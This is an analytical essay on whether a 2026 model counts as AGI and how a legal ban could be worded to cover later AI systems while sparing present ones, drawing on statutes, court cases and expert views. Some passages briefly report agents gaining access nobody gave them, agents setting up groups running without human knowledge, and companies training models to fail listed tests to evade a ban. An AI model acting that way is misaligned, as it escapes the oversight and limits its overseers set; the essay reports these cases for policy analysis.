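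ARC Prize's denial is more notable because its president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model the organisation had ever tested, in a statement quoted by Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It had said before the release that a perfect score on its games would not be proof of AGI. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with its standard scaffold, but Astra reached only 62.7 per cent with that scaffold.

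Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has a more practical standard. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, he said the agent people want is like an employee or an intern, and put AGI about a decade away. He said models were poor at using computers and could not learn continually, so a user could not tell them something once and expect them to remember it. Astra's results have weakened the complaint about computers more than the one about learning. Karpathy has also pointed out that the same model may solve a complex mathematical problem and fail at what he calls "some very dumb problems".

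Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind these models, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If his prediction is right, improving chat models will never produce a machine that matches people in every respect, but a chat model could still fall under a statute with a lower threshold.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026, and the median expert put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. This is weaker evidence that AGI has not yet arrived than it may appear, because the survey's definition is very demanding. AI would have to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that outperformed nearly all accountants, lawyers and programmers but not the best tenth of psychotherapists would fail. An expert could therefore answer 2050 and still agree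 with every factual claim Chen and his colleagues make. The survey also predates Astra's release.

Even people who expect rapid progress may think the important systems don't exist yet. On 19 November, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that AI capable of all remote work might or might not arrive within a year. Such a system would be closer to full AGI in Aguirre's sense than to anything Brockman claimed for Astra.

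### Does AGI mark a threshold at all?

Others reject the question of whether AGI has arrived. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace the disagreement to values in *Unsocial Intelligence*, and would not expect any test to reveal when AGI truly arrived. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term's meaning has shifted since it left the technical literature.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that the world does not change suddenly when a model crosses a line in ability. Their argument would hold even if everyone agreed on a definition of AGI. Hospitals, banks and schools need years to reorganise their work around a new technology, so its effects depend on how people adopt it. Businesses and governments would therefore have no particular action to take if someone announced that AGI exists. They also distinguish capability from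 power. A model that could trade shares brilliantly has no influence on the market until someone gives it an account and money.

This suggests regulating what people may connect a model to, instead of banning models above some level of ability. That approach is sensible for the trading model but less reassuring for a model that is good at breaking into computers, because it could gain access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

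Agüera y Arcas and Norvig agree with part of this view, despite their title. They prefer a "multidimensional scorecard" to a yes-or-no verdict, and they argue that apparent jumps in ability can come from how people mark tests. Larger models seem to acquire five-digit arithmetic suddenly if a test gives credit only for completely correct answers, but their scores rise gradually if it includes easier sums and gives partial credit. The essay does claim a real break between narrow and general systems, but it places the ChatGPT of 2023 on the general side, so the break doesn't help anyone who wants to stop only the next generation.

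Under an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. In October 2025 the companies added a requirement that an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI. By the time Astra came out, they had dropped the AGI condition. Siegler remarks that they could never agree on what AGI was, even though so much depended on it. Two companies with expert lawyers and a shared interest in a workable contract gave up on the term, so a legislature should not expect a court to apply it without further guidance.

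### Which disagreements are about facts?

The claimants and the sceptics ask for different things. The table gives the main requirements, so far as each has stated them.

| Position | Breadth | Expert level | Autonomy | Reliability | Continual learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Nearly any measurable task that people can pose in language | No | Left open | No | No; learning within a prompt is enough |
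| Chen and colleagues | Almost all human cognitive tasks | Strong performance; expert results count as evidence | No | Errors do not disqualify | Fast learning is not required |
| Brockman, on OpenAI's newer wording | "Generally" | Smarter than humans, without saying which | Not mentioned | Not stated | Not stated |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Many environments, including unfamiliar ones | Not stated | Partly; an agent has to achieve goals | Yes | Must adapt to what is new |
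| Karpathy | The work of an employee at a computer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ARC Prize | Any skill a human can acquire | Human level | Not stated | Not stated | Must learn as efficiently as people |

Much of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed about what Astra can do. If everyone accepted that it can handle an enormous range of questions but cannot get better at a job over several months, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could still call it AGI, and Karpathy could still refuse to. Similarly, Chen and Conner both accept that models wait for someone to set a task, but they disagree about whether this matters, which no experiment would settle.

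The dispute about robustness is factual. Marcus expects Astra to struggle with open-ended work, while OpenAI promotes it for complex professional work with little supervision. Researchers could test this by giving Astra jobs nobody had prepared for it and asking independent clients to judge the results, as the Remote Labor Index did with earlier agents. LeCun's prediction is also factual, but only time can test it. A court would need such evidence if the statute required dependable performance, but could ignore it if the statute required only breadth.

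### From "AGI has arrived" to "the ban applies"

A claim that AGI has arrived does not prove that a ban applies unless the claimant's standard for AGI includes everything the ban requires, just as a car licence does not show that someone can drive a lorry. The table applies this rule to two claims, assuming each is true.

| Text | If Chen and colleagues are right | If Astra is "generally smarter than humans" |
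|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar ban, first wording | Applies | Applies |
| Sanders–Casar ban, amended wording | Does not follow; matching people is not enough | Applies, if "generally" means in most domains |
| Aguirre's three-property test | Does not follow; autonomy is missing | Does not follow; autonomy is missing |
| Superintelligence statement | Does not follow | Does not follow; the standard is all humans at essentially all tasks |
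| Sanders–Casar pause and MIRI's treaty | Irrelevant; only computation and dates count | Irrelevant; only computation and dates count |

The inference is strongest for the first Sanders–Casar wording. A system that performs strongly on almost all human cognitive tasks surely matches people across "a broad range of domains or tasks". If a legislature had passed that wording, prosecutors could have used the San Diego academics' argument unchanged.

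Their argument would establish two of the three properties in Aguirre's test. The regulator would need separate evidence of the third, autonomy, which the record of present agents probably supplies. So a model may well meet the test, even though the argument that AGI has arrived does not prove it. Even then, Aguirre's plan would require approval for the model rather than prohibit it.

A developer could argue the opposite, that a ban cannot apply because AGI has not arrived. This works only if a model must have what the sceptics say is missing before the law covers it. Marcus's doubts about robustness would be a good defence against a ban on full AGI, but a poor one against the Sanders–Casar rules on precursor traits. A model that can help to design a weapon has one of those traits even if it can't learn a new job.

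The claim also has to be about the right system. Days after Brockman's remarks, OpenAI announced a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. According to the AGI Society, the company credited the proof to an internal model more capable than Astra and used Astra to formalise and check it. Someone who says "OpenAI has AGI" may be combining the best results of several models, whereas a ban on "a system" applies only if one system is capable enough. If a scaffold joined those models to work on a shared task, however, a court might treat them together as a single system.

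Brockman's words could still matter in a trial. The prison sentences in the Sanders–Casar bill are for reckless violations, and recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk. An executive who had told reporters that AGI was here would struggle to claim he had never considered the possibility. But the prosecution would also have to prove that the model met the statutory definition.

No law in force in the United States or the European Union attaches consequences to the arrival of AGI. According to The Next Web, an American executive order from June lets developers show a model to the government before release but states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. The European Commission's powers to evaluate a model apply once it is on the market. OpenAI could therefore release Astra and announce the AGI era on the same day without asking either government for approval.

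### Who gains from each answer

Huang's announcement also promoted Nvidia's chips. Fortune reported that he praised Astra for having trained on 100,000 of them, and that Marcus asked whether he had a financial incentive to declare AGI. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), the post promised 400,000 more processors and appeared on the same day that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Siegler thinks "AGI" has become a marketing term. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that the promise of imminent AGI tilts many policy debates by letting companies present their plans as inevitable and essential for national power.

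An AGI ban would reverse companies' incentive to call their models AGI. If building AGI carried a prison sentence, AI company presidents would stop announcing its arrival, and marketing departments would start describing their models as assistants with many limitations. A law should therefore not depend on whether a developer calls its product AGI.

Critics have interests too. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on the weaknesses of language models, and LeCun runs a company pursuing a different approach. Forrester advises businesses on technology, and "AGI has arrived" is a more urgent message for its clients than "wait and see".

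Campaigners for a ban need AGI to be close but not yet built. If it is decades away, legislators can put off acting. If ChatGPT already counts as AGI, campaigners have to defend withdrawing a popular product, and opponents can ask why the predicted catastrophe has not happened. Supporters of a new prohibition usually read it more broadly than its opponents do. These incentives reverse that pattern for the Sanders–Casar bill, which its sponsors read narrowly and *Reason*, which opposes it, reads broadly.

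## Can a ban be worded to stop later systems and spare present ones?

The simplest way to spare present models is to set a cutoff date. A law can let companies keep selling what they have already released and forbid new models above some limit, as the Sanders–Casar pause and MIRI's treaty would. A ban based on what a model can do is harder to write, because it has to allow this year's best models but forbid next year's. It also has to be worded clearly enough for a court to imprison someone for violating it.

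### Outcomes and precursors

Campaigners often define AGI by its worst possible result, as any AI that could lead to human extinction. Katalina (2025), a corporate lawyer who posts on the forum LessWrong, argues in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* that this cannot work as law, because if extinction defines the forbidden system, nobody will be left to hold the trial. Katalina argues that the law should instead forbid measurable precursors, the features that make a catastrophe possible. Under European data-protection law, for example, a regulator can fine a company for weak security whether or not anyone meant to cause a breach.

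This objection defeats only a definition that applies after the harm has happened. Police can arrest someone for keeping dynamite in a flat before any of it explodes, and a law could likewise forbid AI that creates a risk of extinction. But violations would be hard to prove, because a prosecutor would have to show how likely a given model was to cause extinction, and experts disagree enormously about that.

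The Sanders–Casar bill uses both methods. According to Reason, which quotes the introduced text, the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and then lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has any of them, and internal use counts as deployment. If that account is right, a single characteristic is enough for a ban, which press reports in September had left unclear.

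Katalina's model for a precise ban is nuclear arms control, with its limits of 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids most countries to acquire nuclear weapons, does not define a nuclear weapon. International inspectors use the plutonium and uranium figures to judge how much missing material matters, and the missile figures come from an informal agreement on exports. Officials use these numbers to help enforce a ban on something that everyone can recognise.

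People differ in how they recognise AGI. AI also has no fixed threshold like the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb of a given design, because the computation needed for a given level of AI performance keeps falling.

Katalina suggests the ability to replicate autonomously, acquire resources at scale or deceive systematically as examples of AI precursors, but stresses that these are illustrations rather than proposals. A ban on systems with these abilities might not spare present ones, because METR has already found it plausible that agents inside AI companies could set up a small group that ran without humans knowing. Even a precise list of precursors can therefore cover models its drafter meant to exempt.

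### Fuzzy terms and prison sentences

tsvibt (2024), who admits to knowing almost nothing about policy, points out in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* that courts apply fuzzy definitions all the time. Whether a killing is murder, for example, depends on what the killer intended and believed, which nobody can observe directly. tsvibt therefore considers banning the attempt to build AGI. It could be illegal to conspire to write an AGI, or to pay someone whose job description is to make one. The authorities would presumably close a company founded to build a nuclear bomb even if it had no uranium and its staff were still doing theory on a whiteboard.

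A law of this kind would spare every existing model, because it applies to what people are trying to make next. It might work even though it would be easy to evade in secret, since researchers generally want to publish and to have their society's approval. But a company could evade it openly by rewriting its job descriptions. The post mentions a "generalist scientist tool-AI", which a developer could present as good at thinking and bad at acting. A ban would have to cover such a system, but its developer could plausibly deny that it was AGI.

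Katalina replies that society can absorb a wrong verdict in a murder trial but not a mistake about AGI. Companies also behave differently from most criminals. Multinationals reduce their taxes as far as the law allows and keep audited books to prove it. An AI company could approach a vague limit in the same way and treat any fine as a business cost. Katalina expected an AGI ban to be a product-safety law with fines. The Sanders–Casar bill, a year later, has prison sentences instead, and according to the sponsors' release in the Orlando Advocate, its penalties also apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans.

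The threat of prison makes companies more careful, but it also leads American courts to require clearer wording. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which comes from the constitutional right to due process, a court can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it as they please. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said it tolerates more vagueness when the penalties are civil, because mistakes do less damage. It also considered whether a business can ask a regulator what a rule means, and whether prosecutors must prove that the accused acted knowingly.

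*Johnson v. United States* (2015) shows which kind of wording courts are most likely to strike down. A federal law raised the sentence from a maximum of ten years to a minimum of 15 for some people with earlier convictions for crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The Supreme Court struck down that clause, largely because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate its risk. The Court did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone has actually done.

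Experts can test whether a real model "exceeds human performance across most domains", so that wording is safer than "could lead to" superintelligence. The second phrase is closer to the clause that failed, since a judge would have to imagine what might follow from a trait. The list of six traits would help if a court treated it as the whole definition.

Even the safer phrase does not specify the domains or the comparison group. An executive could test Claude Fable 5.2 in good faith and conclude either that the ban covers it or that it does not. A defendant whose conduct is plainly illegal usually cannot object that a law is unclear at its edges. A vagueness defence would therefore be weakest for someone who had built an unmistakable superintelligence and strongest for the makers of models near the line, such as present ones.

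A clear threshold can partly make up for the lack of an intent requirement, and vice versa. Katalina wants strict liability, which holds developers liable regardless of intent. This is fair if the threshold is a number they can check in advance. A fuzzy term is easier to defend if prosecutors must prove that the accused was trying to build the forbidden thing, as tsvibt's approach would require. A fuzzy term with strict liability and a 20-year sentence would be the hardest combination to defend. American export law, Katalina's own example, avoids that combination because the government can fine a company for an unlicensed export regardless of intent, but prison requires a wilful violation. The Sanders–Casar bill falls between strict liability and a wilfulness requirement, since its criminal penalties cover reckless violations.

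### Europe's definition of a general-purpose model

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition doesn't mention autonomy or compare the model with people.

Because "significant generality" is hard to measure, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a rough test. A model generally counts if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn written descriptions into images or video. A model that only forecasts the weather is too narrow to count, however much computation its training took.

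GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, is over this figure, and so is every frontier chat model since. The developer of such a model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. If the Union kept the definition but replaced these duties with a ban, it would outlaw a kind of model that companies have sold since 2020.

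The EU AI Act places stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of training computation. They must test these models for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Sanders–Casar pause starts at the same threshold but would prohibit the training run itself. The EU Act also lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold does not carry systemic risk, though the burden of proof is on the developer.

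The Act bans certain practices, such as social scoring and some kinds of manipulation, rather than levels of ability. Katalina notes that companies may still develop systems for these practices internally. A chat model is therefore legal in Europe, though its customers may not use it for social scoring.

An AGI ban could also borrow from the rules on systemic risk, which describe "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Used unchanged in a ban, that wording would forbid the best model on the market and then, once that was gone, the next best. But a drafter could instead forbid any new model significantly more capable than the best one released before a fixed date, say 1 January 2027. A regulator would run both models on the same tests with the same scaffolds, and would not have to measure how well people perform.

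This wording would spare every present model by definition, but existing tests might not show when a later model is much more capable. Astra already solves nearly every problem in FrontierMath Tier 4, so a model much better at mathematics could score barely higher. The ban would also need to define "significantly" with a number, and a ban on all improvement would stop a new model that was better only at translating Portuguese.

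### What each drafting choice does to a 2026 model

Suppose again that a regulator divides mental work into 20 fields. This year's best model beats the average adult in 18 of them and the typical specialist in eight, and next year's beats the specialist in 13. If a ban covers systems that exceed the average adult in most fields, both models are illegal. If it covers systems that exceed the specialist in most fields, only next year's model is illegal. If it covers only systems that exceed specialists in essentially all fields, both are legal, and so is every later model until one has almost no weaknesses left.

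The middle wording gives the result the sponsors want, but it leaves little room for error. If the examiners wrongly credit this year's model with three more fields, its count rises from eight to 11 and it becomes illegal too. Widening the required scope protects present models better, because one serious gap, such as weak memory, exempts them, but it also exempts any later model with the same gap.

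A ban that requires autonomy, generality and competence together would spare present agents only if the drafter also raised the individual thresholds, because those agents probably pass all three of Aguirre's tests. S. 2938 adds a fourth element, a system's ability to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. Legisletter's *S. 2938* reports a penalty of at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without complying with the testing rules, so the bill uses its definition of superintelligence to guide federal testing, not to ban anything.

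The number of properties prosecutors must prove also changes their odds in court. If they have an 80 per cent chance of proving each of three required properties, and the chances are independent, they prove all three about 51 per cent of the time (0.8³). If any one of six traits is enough, and they have an independent 20 per cent chance of proving each, they prove at least one about 74 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁶). Real chances would not be independent, but the state would still do better against a developer under a definition that requires any one trait than under one that requires all of them.

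Lists of dangerous capabilities tend to cover present models unless each item has a high threshold. The first of the bill's six traits is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason notes that lawyers could dispute whether the doubling METR found at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but that "automate" has no such qualifier. A drafter could fix this by covering only systems that carry out the whole research process without human direction. No work that Anthropic measured had reached that level, so the ban would probably spare present models. But it would also not cover AI that did 95 per cent of the work and left one decision to an employee.

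A precise list can still name the wrong things. The American ban on assault weapons, in force from 1994 to 2004, named particular gun models and features. In the discussion under Katalina's post, the lawyer praised the ban for its clear definition, but another user replied that many of the features had little to do with how deadly a rifle was. Manufacturers removed the listed features and sold otherwise similar guns. An AI company could get around a list of test scores in the same way, by training a model to fail the listed tests while keeping its other abilities.

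The words "can easily be modified", from the first summary of the Sanders–Casar bill, would make this kind of evasion harder, but they would also make present chat models count as agents. American gun law suggests that courts could apply the phrase. It covers weapons that someone can "readily" restore to automatic fire, and in *United States v. Smith* (1973) an appeals court applied this to a gun that needed about eight hours' work in a properly equipped machine shop. An AI statute could specify how much time, money and skill the modification may take, for example a week's work by a competent programmer using public software, with no further training of the model.

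The burden of proof may matter more than any of these words. In an American criminal trial, the prosecution must prove every element of the crime, so a statute cannot simply require a developer to prove that its model is not superintelligent. A licensing law avoids this problem by making it a crime to train or release a model without approval, which is easy to prove. To get approval, the developer has to persuade the regulator with a safety case, much as a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Aguirre's higher tiers and most of his safe harbours put the burden on the developer in this way.

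Another participant in the discussion under Katalina's post would go further and treat every system as AGI unless someone can verify that it is incapable, for example because its developer trained it only on protein structures. A critic answered that by that logic a glass of tap water would be a nuclear weapon. A third person said some things can be ruled out quickly, since nothing that existed in 1925 is a nuclear weapon, and neither is anything built to a 1925 design.

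An AI ban could spare present systems by exempting a list of models released before the law. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar rule, since it recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967. A court could use the list to identify which models the legislature had decided to tolerate, but an early release date would not make those models safe, just as the treaty's cutoff did not make existing bombs safe.

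| Drafting choice | Effect on the best models of 2026 | Later systems it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with top experts instead of average adults | Spares nearly all | AI that works like a good professional in every field |
| Require essentially all domains instead of most | Spares any model with a serious gap | AI that is excellent at hacking or research but has a poor memory |
| Require all three properties | Spares a plain chat window if the law judges it as sold, but probably not agents | Expert advisers that never act |
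| List dangerous capabilities | Probably covers some | Dangers that nobody listed |
| Add "can easily be modified" | Covers chat models as agents | Few |
| Require an approved safety case | Off the market until approved, unless the law allows a transition | Those that mislead the examiners |
| Compare with the best model on a fixed date | Spares all | Those whose gains the tests cannot measure |
| Exempt models by release date | Spares all | Old models with much better scaffolds |

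### Who decides that a model has crossed the line?

OpenAI and Microsoft tried to settle this question in an AGI clause they have since dropped. At first OpenAI's board could decide when the company had reached AGI, even though OpenAI stood to gain from a decision that would limit Microsoft's rights. In 2025 the companies dealt with this conflict of interest by adding an expert panel, which set a precedent for taking the decision away from the developer. If the panel had confirmed AGI, Microsoft would also have lost its share of OpenAI's revenue. But the companies published no test for the panel to apply, and as far as is publicly known it never ruled on a model, so the clause isn't a precedent for making the decision well.

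A legislature could also rely on an official's judgement instead of a definition. Politico (2026) described a bipartisan House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue to shut down or slow models the government deems too dangerous. Every present model would stay legal until an order came, and the department could respond to a danger nobody had foreseen. But the department answers to the president, and Donald Trump has promised to encourage superintelligence. Another president could use the power against a company whose politics he disliked.

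Giving an agency discretion can work if the agency is professional. A commenter on Katalina's post, who had experience around Japan's tax authority, cited it as an example of deliberately vague rules. The authority publishes answers to companies' questions but isn't bound by them when a company exploits a loophole in bad faith. Katalina doubted that this approach would work well across countries, since a multinational could move its most dangerous projects to one with looser rules.

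It would also fit awkwardly with American law. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. If Congress wants the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence to decide what "most domains" means, it should give the department that power expressly. The department could then publish a list of domains, a comparison group and a set of tests before anyone risked prison. This would help the law survive a vagueness challenge.

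### Should a ban spare present models at all?

Some campaigners want the line at present capability or below it. Katalina reports that some supporters of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, said their goal was to stop development at the current level. MIRI's limit for new training is lower still. The argument for drawing the line this low is that nobody knows where the danger begins. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion recommends starting with an overly broad definition and narrowing it as understanding grows, because every year of delay brings AI closer to the dangerous line and gives companies more time to build political support.

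Katalina takes the opposite view of the politics, arguing that governments are unlikely to stop all frontier development and so will dismiss a ban unless it blocks the most dangerous systems "while still permitting beneficial progress". The Los Angeles Times said in September, when Republicans controlled Congress, that the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass. Democrats have since won both chambers, but ChatGPT's users vote for both parties, and a ban that began by withdrawing ChatGPT might not last long enough for anyone to narrow it.

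The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a law could freeze training at the current level and leave existing assistants on sale. The evidence supports a freeze better than a withdrawal. The breakouts of 2026 and METR's finding about faster research are good reasons to worry about what companies will build next and how they use models internally, but they are much weaker evidence about the danger of the assistants the public already has. Evidence that a released model gave real help with a biological weapon would justify withdrawing that model, whatever its general ability.

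In an interview released on 11 November, Casar suggested starting with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might win some Republican votes, according to Reason. A shorter bill could still cover as many models. If it borrowed the phrase "automate or greatly accelerate" and applied it to what a system is able to do, it could ban the coding agents that the leading companies sell. If it instead banned companies from using AI to run their own frontier research without human direction, customers could keep using the same agents for ordinary programming, but inspectors would have to know what was happening inside the companies.

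### When a better scaffold carries an old model over the line

One might object that any ban worded to spare present models will not spare them for long. Developers keep improving scaffolds, the software around a model, so a model that is legal in January could become illegal by June without any change to its weights. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a scaffold can improve a model's performance.

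How soon this would happen depends on the margin. Suppose a ban allowed agents with time horizons up to four times as long as today's best. At the recent pace METR has measured, with time horizons doubling about every 129 days, agents would reach the limit in about eight and a half months. But that pace comes from new models as well as better scaffolds. If the law also stopped the training of new models, progress would be slower, though nobody has measured by how much.

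Scaffolds cannot supply every missing ability. The agents that made no substantial progress on the questions of two unpublished NeurIPS papers could already write and run experiments. A better scaffold might have helped them check their work, but it is less clear that it would have helped them choose which experiment was worth running. The objection is therefore strong against a ban on particular skills, such as breaking into computers, and weaker against a ban that applies only to systems with expert ability in nearly every field.

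A drafter can prepare for better scaffolds. The regulator could test each model with the best tools available, leave a margin below the limit, and make approval expire after six months or whenever the developer adds a major new tool. A cap on operating speed, like Aguirre's, would limit what a company could gain by running thousands of copies together. These measures work while a company hosts the model, as with Fable 5.2, because the company can withdraw the model from sale if a new scaffold makes it too capable. They come too late for DeepSeek-V3, whose weights anyone could download and keep. For new models of that kind, the regulator has to allow for future scaffolds before the developer publishes the weights.
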